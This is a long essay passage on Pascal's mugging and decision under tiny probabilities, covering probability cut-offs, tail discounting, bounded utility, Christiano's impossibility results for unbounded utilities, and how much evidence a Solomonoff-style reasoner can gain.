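A leverage penalty makes the mugger's story less probable. Other philosophers leave its probability unchanged. Some would treat very small probabilities as zero when making a choice, while others would limit how good or bad any outcome can be. Neither proposal relies on counting how many people could hold a position of great influence.

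### A cut-off for probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg gamble, proposed in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects later attempts to say how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 because this was the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which nobody worries about.

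The philosopher Bradley Monton is the main modern defender of ignoring small probabilities. In 2019 he argued that you should set them to zero before maximising expected utility. His own cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, since he is willing to ignore the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, but he thinks each person may choose a different one within reason. Nicholas Smith had argued in 2014 for the weaker view that rationality permits ignoring small probabilities but doesn't require it.

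Any such cut-off gives the St Petersburg gamble a finite value. Under Buffon's cut-off, only the first 13 prizes are probable enough to count, and each adds 1 unit to the expected utility, so the gamble is worth about 13 units. Under Monton's, it is worth about 50.

The cut-off has to apply to posteriors, since a cut-off on priors would discard the correct theory too. In the million-bit example, applying Monton's cut-off of roughly 2^-51 to posteriors removes the look-alike and keeps the law. It also makes the sum that had no limit finite. Posteriors add up to at most 1, so at most 2 quadrillion theories can lie above the cut-off, and a finite number of finite terms has a finite sum.

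Theories above the cut-off still count in full. If a look-alike has a posterior of 2^-50, a promise of a googolplex lives outweighs everything else you care about. Two more bits of evidence against it, the amount in two coin tosses, would lower its posterior to 2^-52, and you would ignore it completely. Beckstead and Thomas object that no cut-off rules out all the objectionable gambles and only those, because a gamble just above the line seems no more reasonable than one just below it. Kosonen suggests that a vague cut-off might soften the objection somewhat.

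### Dividing a risk

Whether a probability is small also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century and is equally likely at any time. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so the chance that it happens in any given minute is about 1 in 5.3 billion. Buffon would ignore the risk in each minute but not the risk over the whole century. Monton's cut-off would also ignore the risk if we divided the century more finely, since the chance for each tenth of a millisecond is about 1 in 3 quadrillion. The same problem arises in Buffon's own example, because a man who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 1 in 28 chance of dying within the year, which few people would ignore.

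The Solomonoff prior makes the problem worse, because we can describe a probabilistic law as a family of programs that differ in how they fill in the bits the law doesn't determine. If your future observations include 51 such bits, the correct law divides into 2^51 programs, each with a posterior of about 2^-51, and Monton's rule discards them all. The cut-off therefore has to apply to laws rather than programs. But grouping can also keep theories that the cut-off was meant to remove, since enough similar theories could together exceed the threshold even if each falls below it.

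Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists this dependence on description among four problems with ignoring improbable states of the world. Another is that you become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below the threshold. You also become indifferent between a risk of a bad outcome and an equal risk of a far worse one. Finally, setting a probability to zero affects acts unrelated to the original danger. For instance, you would turn down any bet on the excluded state, no matter how generous the odds.

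### Small risks that add up

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that it is irrational to neglect small probabilities, because someone who does so can take an enormous risk for almost no reward. Suppose you use Buffon's cut-off and find a button that pays you a cent each time you press it, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing you. You ignore the danger, so each press looks like a free cent. If you set out to press it 60,000 times, you would earn at most $600 and have about a 95 per cent chance of dying.

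Smith and Monton replied that you should evaluate similar choices together. You would then be deciding whether to press the button 60,000 times, and that risk is far too large to ignore. Monton also has a practical defence because his cut-off is lower. He ignores only risks below 1 in 2 quadrillion, so you would have to press the button once a second for about 200 million years to accumulate the same danger.

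That defence fails when many people act at once. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance. If every operator tries, the asteroid has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through. If trying takes a little effort and every operator follows Buffon in ignoring the chance of success, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. The operators could consider their choices together, as Smith and Monton recommend for one person's repeated choices, and all try. But a lone operator with the same chance of success should then do nothing, so what you ought to do depends on the choices of strangers you may never meet or affect.

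### Trimming the tails

Even a single choice can have only improbable outcomes. Pruss (2022) describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large N and pays you that many dollars. You should obviously play, but every payoff has a tiny probability, so if you ignore improbable outcomes, nothing is left to evaluate. You could instead ignore outcomes only until their total probability reaches the cut-off. Pruss objects that this leaves the theory badly underdetermined, because it doesn't specify which outcomes to ignore first. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends Monton's rule, considers a still harder case from Beckstead and Thomas, in which the payoff is a random real number between 0 and 1, so each exact payoff has probability zero.

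One remedy is to treat outcomes as the same if you have no preference between them. This doesn't help with Pruss's game, where every payoff is better than the last, and it leads to strange choices in other cases. If a raffle has 20,000 tickets and two of them win $100, the chance of winning $100 is exactly 1 in 10,000, so you count it under Buffon's rule. If one prize is then raised to $101 and the other to $102, each has a chance of only 1 in 20,000, so you ignore both and regard the ticket as worthless. You therefore prefer the original raffle, although the new one pays at least as much whichever ticket you hold.

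Ignoring improbable outcomes violates dominance, the principle that one act is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case. Kosonen finds that several versions of the proposal violate some form of dominance. One version uses improbable outcomes to break ties, but this doesn't help in the raffle because the options aren't tied. Other versions ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, and some of these allow circular preferences.

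Tail discounting is more promising. You list the possible outcomes of an act from worst to best, cut off a small amount of probability at each end, and calculate the expected utility of the rest. In Pruss's game with 100,000 possible payoffs and Buffon's cut-off, you would remove the ten lowest and the ten highest, and the average would still be about $50,000. The result doesn't depend on how finely you divide the outcomes, and Kosonen finds that the method avoids the violations of dominance.

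Whether tail discounting removes the mugger's promise of a googolplex lives depends on what else you believe. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* reports Kosonen's argument that tail discounting does not ignore human extinction, because better and worse outcomes are both likely enough to keep extinction out of the tails. The same reasoning can help the mugger. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the universe already contains far more than a googolplex of happy lives. Those worlds fill the top of your ranking, so a world in which the mugger saves a googolplex people is not removed and still dominates the expected utility. To avoid this, you would have to rank outcomes by the difference your act makes to them rather than by how good the whole world is.

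Tail discounting also violates Independence, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. If you prefer one prospect to another, Independence requires you to prefer a 1 per cent chance of the first to a 1 per cent chance of the second, provided that the other 99 per cent is the same. Suppose you have a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the second round of a game, where you can choose between $50 and a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 million. If you get there, you will take the ticket, because 1 in 1,000 is well above Buffon's cut-off. Before the game starts, though, your overall chance of winning the million is 1 in 100,000, so you ignore it, but you value a 1 in 100 chance of $50 at about 50 cents. You will therefore pay ten cents in advance to have the ticket withdrawn, even though you could get the same result for free by turning it down in the second round.

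Kosonen considers this kind of exploitation, known as a money pump, perhaps the most serious challenge to every version of the proposal. You could escape it by planning at the outset to take the $50 and then sticking to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. But you would then have to refuse a ticket in the second round that you value at about $1,000. Replacing the cut-off with a rule to ignore whatever you know to be false, such as the mugger's story, doesn't help either. You may know that your lottery ticket has not matched all seven numbers, then lose that knowledge when you learn that it has matched five. Kosonen builds a similar money pump from this.

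Fanatics can also be money-pumped. Suppose a fanatic holds a St Petersburg ticket that pays one unit more than an ordinary one. Any prize it pays will be finite, so once they know the result they will trade the prize and $100 for a new ordinary ticket, which has infinite expected value. They can foresee this and would rather keep the better ticket, so they will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the offer. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues more generally that the objections to moderate views either apply only to their less plausible versions or apply to fanaticism as well.

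That is a fair answer to someone who regards the money pump as a proof of fanaticism, but it doesn't show that a satisfactory cut-off exists. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the cut-off vary with context doesn't help. I find the proposal more convincing as a rule of thumb for agents with limited time than as a theory of rational choice.

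### A ceiling on utility

Capping utility avoids a cut-off on probabilities altogether. A utility function is bounded if there is some number B such that no outcome has a utility above B or below −B. Since posteriors add up to at most 1,

sum of (posterior × size of utility) ≤ B × (sum of posteriors) ≤ B

so the expected utility of every act exists, even under the Solomonoff prior, and de Blanc's theorem does not apply.

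Consider the look-alike in the million-bit example, with its posterior of 5 × 10^-91. Suppose that the difference between the best and the worst possible outcome is worth 10^15 lives, which is about ten thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. The look-alike then contributes at most

5 × 10^-91 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^-76 lives

whether the mugger promises a googolplex or 3↑↑↑↑3. If five dollars is again worth a thousandth of a life, that is 2 × 10^72 times as much as the mugger can offer.

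You would refuse this mugger with any cap below about 2 × 10^87 lives, so the cap could be far above 10^15 and high enough to count all of the 10^80 centuries of life that our descendants might enjoy. But a cap of 10^80 would not protect you from a mugger with a somewhat simpler story. If the story adds only 250 bits to the ordinary law, its posterior is about 5.5 × 10^-76, and paying could be worth up to 55,000 lives. Although any bound makes the sum converge, it must be fairly low to guarantee that improbable theories have little influence on the sum.

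### What the ceiling costs

A bounded function must flatten out somewhere. One simple example gives n happy lives a utility of

U(n) = C × (1 − e^(−n/C))

where C is the cap. When n is small compared with C, this is almost the same as counting lives. With C at 10^15, the value of one more life falls as follows:

| Happy lives that already exist | Value of one more |
|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.99999 |
| 10^15 | 0.37 |
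| 10^16 | 0.000045 |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^-44 |

Kosonen describes a choice between two gambles on a coin toss that shows what this means in practice. We can fill in the numbers using the function above. Under the first option, heads creates 10^17 happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. Under the second, heads creates 10^18 happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. The additional 9 × 10^17 lives add only about 4 × 10^-29 to the utility, so if a headache is as bad as losing a millionth of a life, you should give up the chance of creating them to avoid an equal chance of one more headache. Similarly, if utility has a floor, one more lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of vast numbers of additional miserable lives.

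The cap also makes certainty very valuable when utility is near its maximum. Saving 10^16 lives for certain achieves 99.995 per cent of the available utility, so it is better than a 99.99 per cent chance of saving any larger number, even a googolplex. Your choices can then depend on how good the past was. If humanity's past was probably so good that utility is already near the cap, you might prefer helping a few people in the unlikely case that the past was mediocre to helping a great many in the likely case that it was very good.

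Kosonen proves more generally that anyone who measures the value of a population by adding up well-being, and then applies a bounded utility function to the total, will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some people. This is hard to accept if the reason for maximising utility was to benefit people.

The location of the cap also seems arbitrary. Nothing about happy lives suggests that 10^15 of them are nearly as good as any larger number, or that 10^16 would be a better figure, yet the choice between 10^15 and 10^80 can settle whether you pay. The cap seems less arbitrary if utility is a summary of your preferences. It is then a fact about which gambles you would take, and you don't choose it any more than you choose how much you like apples. This reply works better for one person's cap than for ethics, where we want to know how much the lives are worth and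 not merely how much someone cares about them.

Kosonen points out that bounded utility is nevertheless the orthodox view in decision theory, because the standard axioms imply it when applied to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory. The case for a bound therefore depends partly on how much we would have to give up without one.

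### Christiano's impossibility results

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, shows that preferences of an unbounded kind conflict with very weak principles about gambles. The argument is close to Beckstead and Thomas's, but it does not assume that a utility function exists, or even that preferences are transitive. It uses three conditions:

- *Antisymmetry.* You never prefer A to B and also B to A.
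- *Unbounded utilities.* There is a baseline X₀ and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. You prefer a half chance of the next outcome, with X₀ otherwise, to the certainty of the present one. You also prefer a half chance of X₁ to the certainty of X₀.
- *Dominance.* If you replace every gamble in a mixture with one that you prefer, you prefer the new mixture. The mixture may contain infinitely many gambles.

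Now take a version of the St Petersburg gamble:

½ X₀ + ¼ X₁ + ⅛ X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

where the fractions are probabilities. Replace X₀ with a half chance of X₁, replace X₁ with a half chance of X₂, and continue in this way along the series. By the second condition you prefer each replacement to what it replaced, so by dominance you prefer the new gamble. Its chance of X₁ is half of ½, which is ¼, its chance of X₂ is half of ¼, which is ⅛, and so on. The chances of ending up with X₀ add up to ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + …, which is ½. These are the probabilities we started with, so you prefer the gamble to itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

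A defender of unbounded utility might give up dominance for infinite mixtures. Christiano's second result makes this less attractive by allowing outcomes to be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. It needs only a weaker form of dominance, that a mixture of gambles which are all better than some fixed outcome is itself better than that outcome, and similarly for worse. Let the baseline be 0 and consider a gamble with these payoffs:

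| Payoff | +1 | −3 | +9 | −27 | +81 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |

If you group the payoffs in pairs, starting with +1 and −3, the first payoff in each pair is twice as likely as the second, so the pairs have expected values of −1/3, −3, −27 and so on. Every pair is worse than nothing, so the gamble is too. But if you set the +1 aside and start pairing with −3 and +9, the pairs are worth +1, +9 and so on. The +1 is also good, so the gamble is better than nothing. A friend who had seen the result could make you regret the gamble or welcome it by choosing which pairing to use when telling you roughly how it came out.

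Christiano later became more sympathetic to abandoning even weak dominance, and so tried a principle that seemed harder to doubt. If you are indifferent between some outcome and each of a series of gambles, you should be indifferent between that outcome and any mixture of the gambles. If the payoffs above are changed to +1, −2, +4, −8 and so on, and you pair them from the start, every pair is worth exactly 0, so the whole gamble is worth 0. But if you set the first payoff aside and pair the rest, every pair is again worth 0 and you still have a half chance of +1, so the gamble is better than 0.

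### Ways to keep unbounded utility

Christiano considers several ways to avoid the contradictions and likes none of them much. You could treat all infinitely good gambles as incomparable, but then you would not care about receiving an extra dollar in every possible world, or about doubling the probability of all the good ones. You could allow unlimited misery but not unlimited happiness, which avoids the second result. However, the asymmetry is not very intuitive, and you would still have to give up the stronger form of dominance. Ignoring small probabilities violates dominance even for finite mixtures, because mixing gambles can push an outcome's probability below the cut-off and reverse your preference. Christiano finds this much less appealing than bounding utility. Using hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones, doesn't remove the contradictions.

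Several commenters on the post would keep unbounded utilities and reject the gambles. Both proofs need a gamble with infinitely many outcomes whose utilities grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. If extreme outcomes are always improbable enough, expected utilities exist and you can still mix any finite number of gambles. A leverage penalty is meant to ensure this for your own influence. Christiano replied that such a penalty makes sense for the claim that your decision has a gigantic impact, but not for the value of whole universes. If one person could decide the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people, a universe could also contain that many people making ordinary decisions. The expected number of happy people in our own universe already seems to diverge.

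De Blanc's theorem shows that the Solomonoff prior already includes these gambles when the utility function is computable and unbounded. Anyone who keeps such a utility function can therefore reject the gambles only by replacing the prior.

Another suggestion is to consider only finitely many outcomes at a time. One commenter offers a physical reason: a limit on how much information fits into a given volume would make the number of possible futures finite. That would help only someone who was certain of the physics, and the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to theories without such a limit. Christiano also doubts that the restriction fits the spirit of unbounded utility. If each decision you face has finitely many outcomes but there are infinitely many decisions you might face, then your parents' decision about how to raise you had infinitely many possible outcomes.

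Christiano thinks a defender of unbounded utility might do best to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and develop another way to compare uncertain situations. Nobody in the discussion offered a worked-out replacement, and one commenter doubted that any would be satisfactory. Another preferred to keep stochastic dominance, which compares gambles by their chances of reaching each level of value, and drop the principles about infinite mixtures.

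Our preferences may really be unbounded, even if that is inconvenient. Christiano had in mind an older reply to the philosopher Vann McGee, who had argued that people with unbounded utilities can lose for certain on an infinite series of bets. Its author replied that "the utility function is not up for grabs", because he loved life without limit and didn't think the failure of a theory of choice was a reason to change that.

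A sceptical commenter replied that it is easy to claim unbounded utility even if the claim has no connection to how you make decisions. Nobody makes everyday choices as if the expected utilities diverged. On this view, human values were never defined for numbers like 3↑↑↑3, and a bounded function describes them at least as well as an unbounded one. Mennen likewise suspects that utility proportional to the number of people yields no coherent preferences. The commenter's argument is a good reply to someone who reports feeling boundless concern, since no feeling distinguishes 10^17 people from 10^18. It is weaker against the headache case, because we can understand that 10^18 people are ten times as many as 10^17 without picturing them.

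Christiano expects large but bounded utilities to lead to fairly normal behaviour. If there is some way to obtain 3↑↑↑3 units of utility and your bound is high enough for you to care about it, the best way to pursue it is probably to keep your options open, find out what is going on and stay sane. This assumes that investigation can improve the odds, even for theories that start with a tiny prior.

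## Whether evidence can settle a theory with a minute prior

A theory with a minute prior can become probable after very little evidence. Hutter imagines a sequence in which every observation is the same picture, and the picture takes about a million bits to describe. The theory that this picture will repeat forever starts with a probability of about 2^-1,000,000, or 10^-301,030. After a couple of identical pictures, both a person and a predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior would expect the next one to be the same. The first picture alone supplies about a million bits of evidence.

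The example works because the data contain enough information to offset the theory's tiny prior. The mugger's evidence may not contain enough, and other theories may fit all possible evidence so well that nothing could count against them.

### The most that observations can do

A program can consist of a short instruction to copy the rest of the program to the output, followed by the record x itself. If the instruction takes c bits and x is n bits long, the program has n + c bits, so

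M(x) ≥ 2^-(n + c)

No theory can give x a probability above 1, so when Bayes' rule divides by M(x), a theory with a prior of 2^-L gets a posterior of at most

2^-L / 2^-(n + c) = 2^(n + c − L)

So n bits of data can raise a theory's probability by at most n + c bits. The limit is much lower for repetitive data, because we can replace the copying program with the shortest program whose output begins with x. If x is a row of 1s, that program is only a few bits long, so a row of any length can raise a theory's probability by at most those few bits.

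Suppose your senses deliver a million bits a second for a century. That comes to about 3.2 × 10^15 bits, which could multiply a theory's probability by at most about 10^(9.5 × 10^14). To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, you would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, or the experience of about 10^85 such centuries.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky gives a looser ceiling of 10^(10^26) to 1. He also assumes a megabit a second for a century, and adds that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. These assumptions give a much lower ceiling of about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1, since each of the 3.2 × 10^15 bits can favour one theory over another by at most a trillion to one. This is still higher than the ceiling above, because it comes from comparing a theory with a single rival, which might predict the record very badly. Under the Solomonoff prior, the theory is compared with all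 its rivals at once, including the program that copies the record. The difference doesn't matter for the mugger, since a googolplex is far larger than all three figures.

Under the Solomonoff prior, one surprising bit can supply dozens of bits of evidence, but not 10^100. You can take any program that fits your record so far and add an instruction to flip the nth bit it prints. The instruction takes about K(n) bits, so an unexpected nth bit always has a probability of at least about 2^-K(n). Even for the last bit of a century-long record, K(n) is at most about 63, plus a constant. One commenter on the essay objected that probability theory sets no such ceiling. That is true of priors in general, since you could give a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to the next bit being a zero, and a zero would then supply all the evidence anyone could want.

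The commenter also suggested giving a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to seeing a hole open in the sky, so that the sight would convince you. But then you would have to consider it equally unlikely that you would dream of such a hole, or that somebody would drug you and project one onto the clouds.

The same ceiling applies to facts that were known before a theory was proposed. Hutter discusses whether the odd motion of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein, could support general relativity. Under the Solomonoff prior it can, because a theory's prior depends on its length and not on when somebody thought of it. But building known data into a theory lengthens it by about as many bits as the data then appear to provide. A mugger who reads about an earthquake and then claims to have caused it therefore does not make his story more probable.

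If description length is the only penalty, this ceiling doesn't prevent evidence from overcoming the low prior of the mugger's claim. We took his promise of a googolplex lives to be 10,020 bits long, and your eyes deliver that many bits in a hundredth of a second. The ceiling matters when something else, such as a leverage penalty, makes the prior far smaller. In practice, though, the chance of deception usually sets a much lower limit on how strong the evidence can be.

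### Evidence that somebody could fake

Let f be the probability that you would see the same evidence if the theory were false. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1/f, so

posterior odds ≤ prior odds / f

Suppose f is 10^-12. The strongest possible evidence can then raise a theory's odds from 10^-9 to about 1,000 to 1, which is enough to believe it, but from 10^-30 to only 10^-18. In the second case, you should conclude that the evidence was fake.

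The relevant probability is the chance of getting this particular evidence by mistake. In the coin-toss example, one record in a thousand contained an error, but the errors were spread over about a million sequences, which brought f down to about 10^-9. A confidence trickster's false evidence isn't spread out this way, because he stages whatever would support his story.

More detail therefore helps you rule out random hallucination, but not deliberate deception. Each further bit of an orderly record makes it less likely that random misfirings in your brain produced it. Yudkowsky argues that even among 10^80 future lives, the people who randomly hallucinate a life on Earth would not outnumber the people who really live here. But someone who controls everything you see could supply as much orderly detail as you asked for.

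Additional witnesses help only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each witness to the hole in the sky has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being mistaken. Ten witnesses would then bring f down to 10^-30. But if there is also a 10^-12 chance that a single deception fooled them all, f cannot fall below 10^-12 however many witnesses there are. Four witnesses already bring f down to about 2 × 10^-12, so adding more can at most halve it.

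This argument is easy to misuse by setting f too high. Yudkowsky warns against placing yourself in a large class of deluded people who think they are important, and then treating each new piece of evidence as something a deluded person would also believe. If f is one half for everything you could learn, each discovery at most doubles the odds. You could then never discover that you had done something with prior odds of one in a million, although people do such things. An estimate of f should depend on how often that kind of evidence misleads people, and evidence from a laboratory does so less often than evidence from a man in an alley.

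### Theories that no observation contradicts

Rathmanner and Hutter note that we can never completely validate a scientific hypothesis. One reason is that some rival hypotheses make the same predictions, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1.

Not all sceptical theories have this advantage. Suppose you suspect that your whole life is a hallucination. If you mean that your experiences arise at random, the order in them is strong evidence against the theory. In the million-bit example, the record favoured the law over pure noise by about 399,000 bits. To do as well as the law, the hallucination theory has to predict that your experiences will follow the law exactly. It then contains the law plus k extra bits specifying that nothing outside your mind exists, so its odds relative to the law remain 2^-k forever.

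The same distinction applies to the theory that we live in a simulation. If the simulators have a 1 per cent chance of visibly interfering each year, a thousand years without interference count against that version of the theory by about 14 bits, but not at all against a version in which they never interfere. As such observations accumulate, weight shifts towards the versions without risky predictions.

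#### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance out of randomly moving particles, with false memories of a life. This is extraordinarily rare, but some cosmological theories describe a universe that lasts long enough for these brains to vastly outnumber the ones that evolved. Yudkowsky expects Boltzmann brains, or other exotic minds, to limit what evidence can establish long before his ceiling does. He also argues that in a finite universe they should be much more common than people who can really affect 3↑↑↑3 others.

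You can't refute the theory that you are a Boltzmann brain by waiting. A typical Boltzmann brain falls apart almost at once, so the theory predicts that your experience is about to end. If it doesn't end, the theory could still be true, because you could have formed a moment ago with a false memory of waiting.

The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that this belief undermines itself. The case for thinking that Boltzmann brains are common rests on physics, which in turn rests on telescope observations and experiments. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of those observations are accidents unconnected to any telescope, so you have no reason to trust the physics that led you to the belief. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, because you cannot both accept it and have good reason to accept it. He recommends giving such theories little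 or no credence.

Carroll's argument removes the evidence for the belief, but it does not show that the belief is false. Under the Solomonoff prior, a theory needs no evidence to have some weight, so following his advice to set the weight to zero would change the prior. This change is less necessary than it seems, because very few brains that form by chance have memories as orderly as yours, and a program would need an enormous number of bits to pick one out by its place in the universe. The program could instead search for a brain with exactly your memories, but it would then have to contain a description of those memories, including the law they follow. That would make it another theory that matches the ordinary one and is k bits longer.

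Boltzmann brains are also nearly irrelevant to the choice. If you are one and about to dissolve, there is no stranger and no five-dollar bill, so paying and refusing have the same outcome. Theories with large stakes are a bigger problem, and a look-alike theory can have stakes of any size.

### When the predicted break does not come

Some look-alikes match the ordinary theory until a particular date. One predicts that the laws of physics will change next Tuesday. If Tuesday passes normally, that theory is ruled out, but another predicts that they will change on Wednesday. We can therefore ask how much total weight remains on the theories that predict a later change.

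Hutter provides an answer for computable sequences, which are those that some program can print in full. Suppose the sun has risen every day so far, and write each sunrise as a 1. The Solomonoff prior gives a break on day t a probability of about

2^-K(t)

up to a constant factor, because a program for "all 1s except on day t" has to specify t. For other computable sequences the factor also depends on the length of the sequence's own program.

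The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated that after 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, the chance of the sun failing to rise the next day was 1 in 1,826,215. For a typical day number t of that size, 2^-K(t) lies between about 1 in 1.8 million and 1 in 790 million, ignoring constants. By this measure, the chance of failure on most days is no higher than Laplace's estimate.

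Days with short descriptions are exceptions. A typical number near a million takes at least 20 bits to specify, while 2^20 takes about 9, again ignoring constants. A break on day 2^20 therefore gets at least about 2,000 times the weight of a break on an ordinary day nearby. Hutter admits that this looks odd and could encourage prophets, but he points out that some unusual things happen at simple numbers, and cites the worry about computers failing on 1 January 2000. We also rarely know exactly when a sequence began, and averaging over possible starting points smooths out these peaks in weight.

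These weights have a finite sum, so the total weight on future breaks shrinks towards zero as the days pass. It does so extraordinarily slowly. Let T(N) be the sum of 2^-K(t) over every day t from N onwards, and let g be any computable function that decreases to zero, starting from 1 or less. The drop in g on each day is

a(t) = g(t) − g(t + 1)

and the drops from day N onwards add up to g(N). We can use the drops to design a code in which the number t takes about −log₂ a(t) bits. A program can contain the rules of this code, so K(t) exceeds that length by at most some constant c, which gives

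a(t) ≤ 2^c × 2^-K(t)

Adding this up from day N onwards gives

g(N) ≤ 2^c × T(N)

Bauwens (2013), in *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness*, makes this comparison for every computable series with a finite sum. It shows that T(N) is at least a positive constant times g(N). The same argument applies to the square root of g, which shrinks more slowly, so T(N) divided by g(N) grows without limit for any computable g we choose.

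For example, suppose that 3↑↑↑↑3 takes 200 bits to describe. The theory that the sun will fail to rise on day 3↑↑↑↑3 then keeps a weight of about 2^-200 until that day arrives. No one will live long enough to see the total weight of such theories fall below that.

*Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev 2017) studies how long we have to wait for the total to fall below 2^-n. The waiting time grows faster than any computable function of n. It matches the "busy beaver" number for n, the largest number that any program of at most n bits can print before it stops, if we allow n to shift by slightly more than log n. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) presents this waiting time as the more natural version of the busy beaver when working with probabilities.

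This total differs from the chance of a break on one particular day. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a lower bound on the probability of an error at each step t of 2^-m(t), up to a constant factor, where m(t) is the length of the shortest description of any number from t onwards. This bound is too strong, because it contradicts Hutter's bound, under which the total error for a computable sequence is finite. If a googolplex takes 100 bits to describe, Leike's bound would give each of the first googolplex days an error probability of at least about 2^-100. Those probabilities would add up to at least about a googolplex times 2^-100, and larger numbers with short descriptions would push the sum past any limit.

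Leike's formula is a correct lower bound on T(t), because the remaining total includes the weight of the simplest day still to come. His claim that convergence is slower than any computable function is also true in a weaker form. For any computable function that decreases to zero, the probability of a break exceeds that function on infinitely many days, though not on every day.

Everyday predictions are therefore safe, since a break tomorrow gets little weight after a long run of sunrises, unless tomorrow's day number is unusually simple. But there is no predictable rate at which we become confident that no break will ever come. The mugger can also make his claim without naming a date. His 300-bit clause takes effect only when you hand over the money, so waiting gives you no evidence against it. If you couldn't observe the benefit, paying gives you no evidence against it either.

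### Doubting the prior

So far we have kept the prior fixed and updated on the evidence. If you had given the mugger's story a probability of 10^-100, and then saw evidence that favoured it by 10^10 to 1, Bayes' rule would give you 10^-90. Yudkowsky thinks that a sensible person who saw the sky open would instead ask whether the evidence was weaker than it looked, and whether 10^-100 had been a mistake.

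If a theory is false, the chance of meeting evidence that favours it by 10^10 to 1 is at most 1 in 10^10. Someone with well-calibrated priors who tested one such theory a day should expect to wait about ten billion days for evidence that strong. If you find it sooner, you have probably misjudged something. This argument applies only to theories that somebody picked out in advance. A particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses is also very improbable, but seeing it doesn't give you a reason to doubt your prior, because some such sequence was bound to appear.

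Even a slight doubt about the prior can matter more than the prior itself. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that the story's prior should have been 10^-6. That possibility alone gives the story a probability of 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-12. Evidence favouring the story by 10^10 to 1 then raises this to about 1 per cent, which is enough to take it seriously.

The mugger responds by asking you to imagine that he has opened the sky. You agree that you would then take him seriously. But no evidence could have favoured his story by more than 10^(10^26) to 1, so you must already give it a probability of at least 1 in 10^(10^26). When that probability is multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, the expected number of lives saved is easily worth five dollars.

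We can make his argument stronger. The probability of the story must be at least

P(the sky opens) × P(the story is true, given that the sky opens)

If you think there is a 10^-9 chance that you will see the mugger open the sky, and you would give his story a probability of 1 per cent if you saw it, then you must already give the story a probability of at least 10^-11, before he has shown you anything.

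Yudkowsky still refuses to pay. He concedes that his probabilities are inconsistent, but says this is acceptable for someone with limited computing power. He compares it to giving a theorem a probability of 50 per cent because you can't see whether it follows from your axioms. If someone then shows you a lemma that makes the proof obvious, you might become 90 per cent confident in the lemma and the theorem together. The two together can't be more probable than the theorem alone, so your earlier figure was inconsistent with your new one. You have learned something about what your assumptions imply. On his view, seeing the sky open could reveal a similar mistake, but merely imagining it would not.

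The comparison explains why we need not revise our beliefs whenever someone describes an astonishing event. It is less convincing once you have predicted your own reaction, because you already have that information. If you expect to give the story a probability of 1 per cent after seeing the sky open, you should either raise its probability now or explain why your later reaction would be a mistake. An ideal reasoner with the Solomonoff prior could not use Yudkowsky's excuse, since it would already know the length of every theory's shortest program. Yudkowsky wanted a rule one could build into an AI, and he admits he has not fully specified when evidence should lead the AI to reconsider its prior.

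### Errors in the calculation

The mugger also asks whether anyone could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and expect to be wrong only once, as assigning a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 requires. Yudkowsky says that he could not, but he still won't raise the probability of the mugger's story, because if he did so for every story a stranger might tell, the probabilities would add up to more than 1. He concludes that a hypothesis must meet some condition before we worry about being overconfident in rejecting it, but he does not say what the condition is.

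Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examine the same worry in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with physicists' arguments that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth among their examples. A calculation may show that a disaster is extremely improbable, but the calculation could contain a mistake. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

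Suppose the argument gives X a probability of 10^-30, one such argument in a thousand is unsound, and X would have a probability of 10^-6 if this one were unsound. The chance that the argument is unsound then contributes 10^-9 to the probability of X, which is 10^21 times as much as the argument's own figure contributes. Making the calculation more precise would therefore barely change the total, though a second, independent argument might change it a great deal.

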